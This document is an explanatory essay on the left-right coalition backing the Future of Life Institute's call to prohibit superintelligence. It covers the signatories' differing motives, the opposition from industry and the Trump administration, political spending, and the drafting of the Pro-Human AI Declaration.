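# Cross-ideological coalitions against superintelligence and the political money they face

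## The call to prohibit superintelligence and its opponents

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* online as an open letter on 22 October 2025. In a single sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in".

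The call's signatories, whose names led most news reports, form a cross-ideological coalition. They oppose each other on most political questions and signed for different reasons, but they back one shared demand. They include Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest prize for research that underlies today's AI. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, interpreted Bannon and Beck's presence as an attempt to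 reach Trump's own movement at a time when his White House staff was trying to reduce limits on AI. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed as well, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

The number of signatures is uncertain. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) gave the first count, more than 800. Later on launch day the Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000, and by the end of October it had almost 65,000. The statement's own site now shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. On those figures, about nine in ten signatures arrived within ten days, and few people have joined since. But another page of the institute's lists 134,015 signatories for the same statement, which would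 mean that the total has doubled since October. The lower number is safer to use because it appears on the statement's own site with a breakdown. Neither figure counts only American voters, since the signatories include a former president of Ireland and several British and European parliamentarians.

### What the signatories mean by superintelligence

The institute has not kept to one definition of superintelligence. The preamble to the statement describes it as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which now carries a 2026 date on the institute's site, sets a lower threshold, describing AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence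 Development* treated the word as a synonym for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI roughly on a par with people. These definitions differ widely. A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis, but was mediocre at running a company, might count as superintelligence under the release and would probably not count under the preamble. An open letter can work without a precise definition, but a law could not, because a company would need to know whether its next model counted as superintelligence.

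The signatories object to superintelligence, not to AI as such. The preamble begins with the hope that AI tools will bring health and prosperity, and many of the personal comments that Hardin collected support controllable tools that cure diseases or solve practical problems but oppose machines smarter than everyone. The underlying argument is roughly that people can supervise a tool because they understand its job, can check its output and can switch it off. Such supervision requires the supervisor to be at least as good as the system at noticing errors and anticipating what it will do next. A system better than all humans at essentially everything would be better at those things too, so the means of control would weaken as the damage it could do grew. According to Hardin, leading experts warn that nobody knows how to control such a system. Prince Harry's comment, "There is no second chance",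 adds that a failure might be impossible to undo.

Some of the worries in the preamble, such as economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties, are not about loss of control. An obedient superintelligence could still put most people out of work or help a government watch everybody. This is a reason for having two conditions. Scientists can judge whether a system is safe, but their consensus would not settle whether people want to live alongside it.

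The weak point is the distinction between tools and superintelligence. The most capable models today are general systems, and the same model may write software, answer medical questions and help with research. A developer who steadily improves such a model at everything is making a better tool while also moving closer to superintelligence. The statement does not say at what point development should stop, which any ban on superintelligence would need to specify.

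### Bans, pauses and safety rules

The 2025 statement calls for a conditional prohibition, which would end once stated conditions were met, rather than a permanent one with no built-in condition for lifting it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the statement, went further and denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", describing it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Medicines are regulated on a comparable principle, since a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe. But drug regulators already exist and apply known tests, whereas the statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus was broad enough or public support strong enough, and with nobody to judge those conditions, the prohibition could last as long as a permanent one.

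Nor do all the signatories seem to want the same kind of ban. Bengio wrote about what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Moore called creating such machines immoral and completely unnecessary, and the actor Stephen Fry called the goal "a frontier too far". If a scientific consensus on safety formed tomorrow, Bengio's stated reason for the prohibition would largely fall away and Moore's would not. The same split runs through the poll that the institute released with the statement, which, as reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, found 30% of US adults saying never and a further 34% saying only once it is confirmed safe. The institute's headline figure of 64% matches the two added together. (Transformer, a news site on AI policy, disclosed that the institute gives money to its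 publisher.)

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter had 31,810 signatories, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*. It covered more than the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, because it would have halted the next ordinary model, but the pause could have expired after six months. No major company complied. O'Brien noted that Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding a competing AI company at the time.

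Another 2023 letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not call for a halt. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both signed it. Neither signed the 2025 statement, although its website quotes both on the dangers.

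Calls for a slowdown fall between a pause and a ban, and several appeared in 2026. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by popular online video creators, invites visitors to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Anthropic wants the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Anthropic's proposal stops short of a pause, and even a pause would not prohibit superintelligence.

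Ordinary safety rules let AI development continue but attach duties to it. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, for example, requires AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and have a way to report critical incidents, and it legally protects employees who raise the alarm. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Both men had already signed the call for a prohibition, which is a quite different demand.

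That overlap makes it easy to overcount supporters of a ban. People who want a ban will often accept safety rules as well, at least for now, but supporting incident reporting or even a slowdown does not mean endorsing a prohibition. Some texts add to the confusion by combining these demands. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats the conditional prohibition almost word for word alongside demands for off-switches, independent oversight and honest claims about what systems can do. Ekō runs a sign-up page for the declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, where the short pledge beside the form concerns human dignity and accountable companies and does not mention superintelligence. A reader could sign in good faith for the pledge and later be counted as supporting a ban.

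### Who opposes a ban

The Trump administration opposed restrictions of this kind before the statement appeared. Transformer reported in the autumn of 2025 that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, had dismissed the idea that AI poses an existential risk, and that David Sacks, the White House lead on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Trump made his own view plainer in September 2026, two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reported that he also blamed "negative forces" for predicting harms that he said would not happen. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quoted his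 claim that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

The administration accepts some oversight. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for evaluating the most capable models and giving the government early access to them. At the end of September he announced an accord with AI company leaders that provides for internal and external reviews (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Both arrangements depend on the companies' cooperation.

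Most of the industry also opposes a ban, though its position has shifted. Several companies openly aim to build superintelligence. Before the launch, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the heads of all the major American developers. He told O'Brien that he did not expect them to sign, because each feels "an irresistible pressure to keep going" for fear of being overtaken by a rival. He hoped to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. If Tegmark is right about their motive, they should find it easier to accept a ban that binds every company equally than to stop alone. The slowdown calls of 2026 partly fit that reading, but they do not show that the same executives would accept a prohibition. Investors have less reason to change their position, since even a ban on all companies would threaten the returns they expect.

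Among other objections, opponents argue that a ban would forfeit benefits that more capable systems might bring, above all in medicine and science. Signatories reply that controllable tools can deliver most of these benefits. That may be true, but nobody can know in advance which discoveries would need more than such tools.

The argument against a ban that carries the most weight in Washington is competition with China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Trump as wanting minimal regulation because he sees leadership in AI as central to the contest between the two countries. On this view, an American ban would only mean that someone else builds superintelligence first. The argument is strong if the winner could control what it built, because coming second would then be a serious loss. If the winner could not control it, winning would bring no benefit,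 and the case for an agreement that binds both countries would be much stronger. The statement does not mention any country, so it leaves open whether the United States should stop before others do.

Critics also complained that a ban is unworkable, and faulted the signatories for demanding one without knowing how to carry it out safely. The loose definitions give this complaint some substance. *AI 140 trying to hold the line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that the alternative on offer was to build superintelligence without knowing how to do that safely. This is a fair reply about the burden of proof, but it gives legislators no guidance on how to write the law.

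### Money, votes and the two questions

Opponents of regulation can also act through elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, the best-known super PAC in this field, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Its purpose was to discourage politicians from regulating AI. Super PACs must report their uncoordinated spending on advertisements for or against candidates, called independent expenditures, to the Federal Election Commission. For example, by mid-October 2026, a sister committee of Leading the Future that promotes data centres had spent $400,000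 in support of Darline Graham in South Carolina.

Groups that want binding rules on AI also run super PACs, and Hashim and Irwin judged that these had become major funders by the autumn of 2026. Most of this money comes from groups that do not seek a ban. It may help candidates the coalition likes, but the coalition cannot count it as its own funding.

Much of the legislative fighting concerns preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. A broad federal statute could cancel California's Senate Bill 53 and put nothing in its place. The administration has already tried to restrain state AI laws by executive order. According to *AI 147 flash forward*, another LessWrong post, that attempt might lead to court fights or amount to little. The risk to politicians of taking either side depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters when they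 choose a candidate. A voter may tell a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal and then vote based on food prices.

What the alliance can achieve therefore depends on whether it can hold together and whether it can outweigh the industry's money. These are separate questions because a proposal has to survive every stage of the legislative process, while its opponents need to win at only one. A federal ban, such as the bill of September 2026, would have to get through committees, both chambers of Congress and a president who rejects even a slowdown, so a united coalition could still lose. When the industry asks Congress for a preemption law, the industry is the side that has to win at every stage. Bannon's allies and progressive Democrats could then defeat the bill together even if they agreed on nothing else, including what should happen to AI afterwards.

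## Who joined and why

A group's commitment to the alliance depends on whether a few prominent people signed an open letter, the organisation endorsed a prohibition as a body, or it is using money or staff time to obtain one. Signing a letter takes a minute and commits nobody to anything further, whereas a union has to persuade its members before it votes for a ban, and a charity that pays staff to campaign for one has less to spend on everything else. Motives also matter, because a ban on superintelligence directly serves people who fear superintelligence but does much less for a mother whose complaint is about a chatbot already on sale, or for a teacher who wants AI out of elementary schools.

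### Safety researchers

The fear of superintelligence itself comes mainly from researchers. In a comment that Hardin published alongside Yoshua Bengio's signature, Bengio wrote that scientists must work out how to build AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether the harm would come from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, or from malicious use. He also wanted the public to have a much stronger say. Geoffrey Hinton gave no comment in that release, but his name probably counts for more than a comment would. He shares the computing prize with Bengio, and O'Brien noted that he also holds a Nobel Prize in physics. Opponents cannot easily dismiss either man as ignorant of AI or hostile to science.

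Some current and former employees of the companies agree with them. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of racing toward "self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). Later that month, some current employees endorsed the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and concluded that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Google DeepMind's Swante Scholz, a software engineer who spoke only for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the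 most likely result of the present course. These few statements don't show what most staff believe. Still, unlike outside critics, these employees want Congress to stop a race that their salaries depend on.

The Future of Life Institute does most of the organising. It has more than 35 full-time staff, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign called Protect What's Human. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), a far-left attack on the alliance. The institute is the organisation that most clearly wants a prohibition, but it describes the campaign's aim as federal and state safety rules, which fall short of one.

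### Former national-security officials

Mike Mullen's and Susan Rice's reasons are harder to determine, because the institute's release includes no explanation from either. Two less famous signatories with government experience did explain theirs. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, wrote that until developers know that a technology as lethal as humanity "cannot escape human control, it must not be unleashed". Mark Beall wrote that superintelligence without proper safeguards could amount to "power without moral restraint". Both men fear the technology itself. But Wolfsthal's comment is about artificial general intelligence, a lower threshold than superintelligence, and "unleashed" could refer to releasing a system, whereas the statement also covers developing one.

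Former officials bring credibility on rivalry with China, the source of the most damaging objection to a ban. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has presumably thought about that rivalry more than most people who sign open letters, and his signature suggests that he does not find the objection decisive. But without his reasons, a senator who wants to answer Johnson has only Mullen's reputation to cite.

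### Populist conservatives

Steve Bannon is at least as angry at the people who run AI companies as at the machines. In a statement to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, he said that "the Oligarchs" had lied about the dangers of moving fast without guardrails and had "put the nation and mankind in jeopardy". A safety researcher could give the same warning about jeopardy, but his attack on the oligarchs extends to AI a complaint that right-wing populists have made about large technology companies for years. Bannon and Glenn Beck bring the coalition an audience that includes many people who would probably not read a letter from computer scientists, or would distrust it if they did.

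Amy Kremer's activism is less directly about superintelligence. Her earlier group, Women for America First, organised the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol. Her current one, Humans First, has been running a 35-stop bus tour called "Data Center Revolt", according to the World Socialist Web Site. The tour takes staff and money, so Humans First is putting in more effort than most of the alliance, but its target is the buildings that house AI computers. These are connected to superintelligence because developers need enormous computing power to train their best models, but the connection is loose. Moving a planned data centre to the next state would satisfy a resident who fears higher electricity bills but not a researcher who fears loss of control.

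Some conservatives have a religious reason for wanting humans in charge. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican and a leader of the House Freedom Caucus, told the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026 that "God gave us dominion over this planet". On that view, handing control to a machine would be wrong even if the machine were proven technically safe and governed well.

Populist conservatives bring votes and airtime but little campaign money. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over American AI policy, found that these conservatives had no super PAC money in the 2026 elections and appeared mainly as voters who had turned against data centres.

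### Progressives

Bernie Sanders came to the issue of superintelligence through his concern about jobs. At an April 2026 event with the leaders of several large unions, he asked how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan, according to Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. He acknowledged that AI and robotics had some positive uses and asked how they might improve life for people other than billionaires. He also said at the event that "what they want to do is replace human workers", referring to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). These complaints would apply even if AI were neither smarter than everyone nor out of control.

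By September, Sanders was making a different argument, about human control. He asked Cappelletti whether people really wanted a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", and answered that he did not think so. The announcement from his Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, combines this argument with his older complaint about oligarchs, saying that the bill would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His ban would be permanent, which goes further than the statement that Bannon and Hinton signed.

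Gage identifies a progressive faction of "AI populists", made up of tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. They could in principle accept superintelligence under democratic public control, and for them a ban is a way to keep the technology out of the hands of a few companies. Sanders's question about a machine that acts independently raises an objection that also applies to publicly owned superintelligence, because public ownership would not help if the public could not control the machine.

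Progressives supply members of Congress who will write and sponsor a bill, which signatures alone cannot provide. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, but his sponsorship does not commit its other members.

### Religious leaders

Some headlines mentioned the Pope because Paolo Benanti, a Church adviser, had signed. Benanti signed for himself, and an adviser cannot commit the Church. Pope Leo XIV has said a good deal himself, and those statements are the evidence for his position.

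Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching called *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI, and presented it in person in May 2026 alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The encyclical called for robust regulation and a slowdown (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*), but it does not discuss superintelligence. Leo came much closer to the subject in September 2026, when he told reporters on a flight home from France that people should take experts' warnings seriously, and that the Vatican was promoting study and dialogue so that AI "does not get to a point where it could destroy humanity" (The Dialog, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*, 2026). He added that he was not in a panic and slept at night. The Vatican now has a commission on AI, which began as a way to coordinate the use of AI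 within Vatican City and to examine its risks and benefits.

A month later Leo came closer still to the statement's reasoning. Silverman reported his view that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than one that is "exceptionally powerful but whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". The call for a prohibition rests on nearly the same distinction, between tools and superintelligence. Leo said people had a responsibility to reject some applications of AI where necessary, and he asked for international institutions that could examine decisions about AI and provide remedies for harm. He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because victims would then have to confront "a faceless entity" while the humans responsible escaped blame. In the same address he asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human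 control. He has not called for a ban on superintelligence, so counting the Catholic Church among the supporters of one goes beyond his words.

The evangelical signatories differ in a similar way. Johnnie Moore rejected superintelligent machines outright as immoral and unnecessary. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals warned against a race to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves room for building it with such parameters. Kim's signature does not bind the churches in his association. He later spoke at the September assembly, as did Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

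Religious leaders can reach congregations that meet every week and include voters of both parties. Moore also has a connection to Trump that few other signatories can match. Religious leaders' most distinctive concern is human dignity. Leo has complained that society calls computers intelligent while struggling to recognise the dignity of human beings. That objection applies to both current chatbots and future superintelligence, so religious leaders have less need than most groups to choose between present and future harms.

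### Unions

Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime". She said workers were not against technology but "anti-greed", as quoted in the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. She objects specifically to unregulated AI, and wants workers to help write the rules.

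The federation's documents support this. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of principles published a week before the statement on superintelligence, describes a future in which new technology makes work better and safer. It calls for worker input during research and development, negotiated protections and enforcement strong enough to deter bad employers. At its 2026 convention, the federation adopted a resolution calling for guardrails, according to People's World's *Major resolutions passed by AFL-CIO reflect strong, growing labor movement*. The summary by the North Shore AFL-CIO, a local labour body, places AI in a resolution on good jobs, alongside manufacturing, infrastructure and trade.

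After the convention, Mueller suggested to Shuler that she would not support a moratorium on data centres, and she confirmed this with a "No". Sanders wants a moratorium. Building trades workers earn wages from data centre construction, and delegates had decided to ask for union jobs, careful use of water and electricity, and a fair contribution from the owners. Someone who opposes a moratorium might still accept a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built, because the ban would not cancel any current building contract, though Shuler did not ask for one in that exchange.

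Other unions have gone into more detail. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), delegates to the August 2026 convention of AFSCME, a union of public employees, complained that officials use AI as an excuse to cut services, eliminate jobs and outsource work. In the Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools that Supplement Workers* (2026), delegates pressed for bargaining rights over AI for public employees and for retraining money for people who lose their jobs, though the title sounds like the statement's case for tools over superintelligence.

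The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) adopted the broadest list of demands in July 2026. In AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the union asks for:

- a legally enforceable right to bargain over how employers buy, introduce and monitor AI;
- a "tech tax" on large technology companies, AI-driven profits and data centres, to pay for schools, pensions and retraining;
- limits on the carbon emissions and water use of AI infrastructure;
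- no student-facing AI in elementary schools, and a ban on companion chatbots (which simulate human relationships) until at least age 16;
- protection for workers who refuse to use unsafe or untested systems.

The resolution does not mention superintelligence, though it cites Pope Leo on the effects of technology on the young. The union also promotes its own academy, which trains teachers to use AI. When she spoke to Curi, Randi Weingarten, the union's president, praised an agreement with Microsoft on protecting students' data. She wanted elected officials to say that they would "make safety as important as innovation". She was asking for the two to be given equal weight, whereas a prohibition puts safety first until scientists and the public are satisfied.

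Shuler and Weingarten both spoke at the September assembly, where union leaders had more practical power than almost anyone else. Shuler described a network of local labour councils that sends members to lobby their state legislatures, as they had already done in Massachusetts, Illinois and New York. She has also joined state labour leaders from California, Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina in asking for state safeguards, according to AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. Neither the councils nor the state leaders are yet campaigning for a ban on superintelligence.

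### Performers and bereaved parents

The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the statement for reasons that mostly concern products already on the market. He wanted AI that could cure diseases and strengthen national security, and asked whether it also had to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" (slop is slang for low-quality AI content). He claimed that this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence, but the statement's preamble uses the word differently. Gordon-Levitt knows the industry better than most actors, since his wife, Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board before the 2023 crisis in which Sam Altman briefly lost his job. He may have been trying to tell the public that the companies' grand goal and their irritating products have the same source, rather than misunderstanding the term.

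Other performers signed for other reasons. Stephen Fry, like the researchers, worried about a power "that we could neither understand nor control". The musician will.i.am signed although he has embraced AI in making music. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, spoke at the September assembly.

Artists' economic grievance is that companies copy their work. AFT's resolution includes writers and artists among the people whose labour AI developers use, often without consent or payment. A ban on superintelligence would not resolve that complaint, because today's systems can already copy a style or a voice. Performers mainly contribute fame, which got the statement into newspapers that do not usually cover AI policy.

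Child-safety campaigners are responding to harm that has already happened. Megan Garcia's son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. She wants Congress to protect children from both social media and AI, and told Curi she hoped both parties would treat the issue as central to the midterm elections. Other parents whose children died by suicide after talking to chatbots also took part in the assembly, according to NPR. These parents have no large organisation or fortune, but legislators find it hard to dismiss a grieving parent's concerns as speculative, as they often do with warnings about extinction.

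The remedies that fit Garcia's case are safety duties, age limits and liability for companies that sell dangerous chatbots to children. A ban on superintelligence would not have changed the product her son used. Some of the institute's other work deals with such products. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida state agencies, at the direction of Governor Ron DeSantis, to train crisis counsellors and set up a form for reporting harm from companion apps.

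### How far each group has committed itself

The prominent names make the alliance look more committed to a ban than it is. The table lists each group's support for a ban separately from the work it funds or staffs.

| Group | Main fear | Furthest step toward a ban | Where money or staff go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Loss of control of superintelligence | The Future of Life Institute endorses and organises the call | The institute's statement, assembly and campaign for safety rules |
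| Former security officials | Loss of control; an unrestrained new power | Individuals signed | No visible spending |
| Populist conservatives | Technology oligarchs, data centres, human dominion | Bannon and Beck signed | Kremer's tour against data centres |
| Progressives | Lost jobs and concentrated power, joined in 2026 by loss of control | Sanders and Casar wrote a permanent ban | Congressional work on the bill; election spending against the industry's influence |
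| Religious leaders | Loss of human dignity and responsibility | Benanti, Moore and Kim signed | The Vatican's general work on AI |
| Unions | Lost jobs, surveillance, weaker bargaining | Leaders spoke at the assembly | State lobbying and elections, for worker protections |
| Performers | Imitation, copying, poor content | Individuals signed | No visible spending on a ban |
| Child-safety groups | Harm from chatbots and social media | Parents spoke at the assembly | Advocacy for child-safety laws |

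The third column needs one qualification, because the organisations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 accepted a conditional prohibition as one of its 33 principles. An organisation's endorsement means more than a speech but less than a vote on a ban alone, because it may approve of a long list while caring about only a few of the items. There is no public sign that AFL-CIO or teachers' union members have voted for a prohibition as a demand of their own, or that any large church has done so.

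The last column is more worrying for supporters of a ban. Apart from the institute and the bill's two sponsors, almost everyone who spends money spends it on a goal other than a ban. Even the teachers' union, which helps fund a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance, is paying to make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates.

### Why people with other grievances might still back a ban

Unions have the best reason to join. They mostly ask for a say in how employers use AI, and employers grant it partly because workers can strike. An office employer with access to superintelligence could ignore a strike because it would not need the strikers, and the right to bargain would then depend on the law alone. A ban on superintelligence would therefore protect the bargaining power that unions need to win their narrower demands. The argument is weaker for electricians and plumbers, whose work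 is partly physical and who may earn good wages from the data centre boom in the meantime.

A similar argument applies to concentrated power. AFT's tech tax requires a government strong enough to collect it. A company that alone had superintelligence might outplan its regulators and outspend every opponent, and by then it would be late to start taxing the company. Progressives who care mainly about who controls AI have reason to keep anyone from gaining this most extreme form of control. This holds even if the researchers are wrong and a superintelligence would obey its owners perfectly, since the danger of concentrated power is greatest in that case.

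For parents and performers the link is less direct. The best argument for it probably concerns the burden of proof. Companies gave children chatbots before anyone had shown they were safe, and families had to prove the harm afterwards. Under the statement's conditions, developers of superintelligence would have to wait for scientific consensus and public consent. If Congress accepted that principle for the most powerful systems, it would be harder to argue that a companion app for teenagers deserved less caution. Gordon-Levitt's complaint suggests another link, that companies rush out addictive products because they need money and users for the race. This is plausible, but a company that could no longer build superintelligence would still want advertising revenue, and might pursue it harder.

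These groups would also lose little from a ban, and supporting it earns them help in return. Labour and AI safety groups already support each other's causes. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, and the AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI legislation. The Future of Life Institute signed later, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). A safety group that signs a letter on workplace rights can reasonably ask unions to come to its assembly.

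The main counterargument is that a ban could draw attention away from existing AI products. Congress passes few laws about AI, and a member who voted for a distant-sounding ban could tell voters that the problem was solved while chatbots and hiring software stayed the same. Lawmakers could just as easily offer a child-safety law in exchange for weaker rules on AI generally. Garcia has already refused a bargain of that kind, telling Curi that parents "don't trade lives" and that she would not accept a good Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for a bad AI law. Her refusal is encouraging for the alliance, though other groups with narrow demands might accept such an offer.

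How much a ban would help workers also depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, the ban would take effect at about the point where AI could replace an ordinary office worker, which is what many union members fear. The statement's preamble sets a much higher threshold, and employers could dismiss a great many people before any system reached it.

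## How people who disagree came to sign the same text

The 2025 statement on superintelligence relies on what Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, called an incompletely theorized agreement in the 1990s. In such an agreement, people settle on an outcome without agreeing why it is right. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species because God created it and another because it might yield a medicine, and both can vote for the same protection.

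The statement's single sentence follows this pattern. It names an outcome, a prohibition, without giving a reason for it. The preamble lists several dangers, but a signatory needs to believe in only one. The sentence does not specify how the prohibition would work, including who would enforce it, what the penalties would be and whether a treaty has to come first. The two conditions for lifting the ban also make the statement easier to sign. Johnnie Moore and Yoshua Bengio disagree about whether superintelligence should ever exist, but they would not have to argue about it unless a safe design and public support were close.

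Even a well-worded statement needs someone to sign it first. A conservative broadcaster whose name appeared only beside computer scientists and Democrats might look to his listeners as if the other side had recruited him. The Future of Life Institute gathered well-known names from each camp before the launch and published them together, so Glenn Beck's name appeared with Steve Bannon's. People who signed later could find someone like themselves on the list. The institute then had to turn the list of names into a coalition that could lobby and advertise, and it began by seeking agreement on a longer text.

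### From one sentence to 33 principles

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, tested the idea at a meeting in Manhattan and then invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that they did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. The Future of Life Institute's page for the meeting, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives the dates as 26–28 January 2026 and lists participants from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Progressive Democrats of America, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and groups of bereaved parents. At least a dozen of the institute's staff also attended, including a liaison to religious groups and an organiser who works with unions.

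The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. It had invited industry figures to its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that it excluded the industry deliberately this time because corporate interests had ended up dominating other events. The precaution was reasonable, but it meant that the meeting could show only agreement among the industry's critics.

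The institute that organised the meeting shaped the text as well as the guest list, and wrote the preamble itself. Richardson, communications director of an interfaith group that signed, writes in *Keep the Future Human* that Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, opened the meeting by asking for a declaration by the end of it. Participants then discussed set questions about concentrated power, human dignity and personal freedom, which correspond to three of the declaration's five headings. The other two are human control and company accountability. People outside the institute also helped to shape the text. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, describes several drafting workshops before the New Orleans meeting ratified the text, and Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union helped to draft it, though she could not attend the meeting.

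Participants agreed quickly. According to Nguyen, 94% of them approved even the least popular principle. That is impressive for a group that included both Bannon's technology editor and the people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, but it does not mean that 94% accepted the whole declaration. If each of the 33 principles had 98% support, and objecting to one made a person no more likely to object to another, only about half of the participants would have accepted them all. The true share was probably higher, because people who object to one principle tend to object to others too, but a long list still gives everyone more chances to find something unacceptable.

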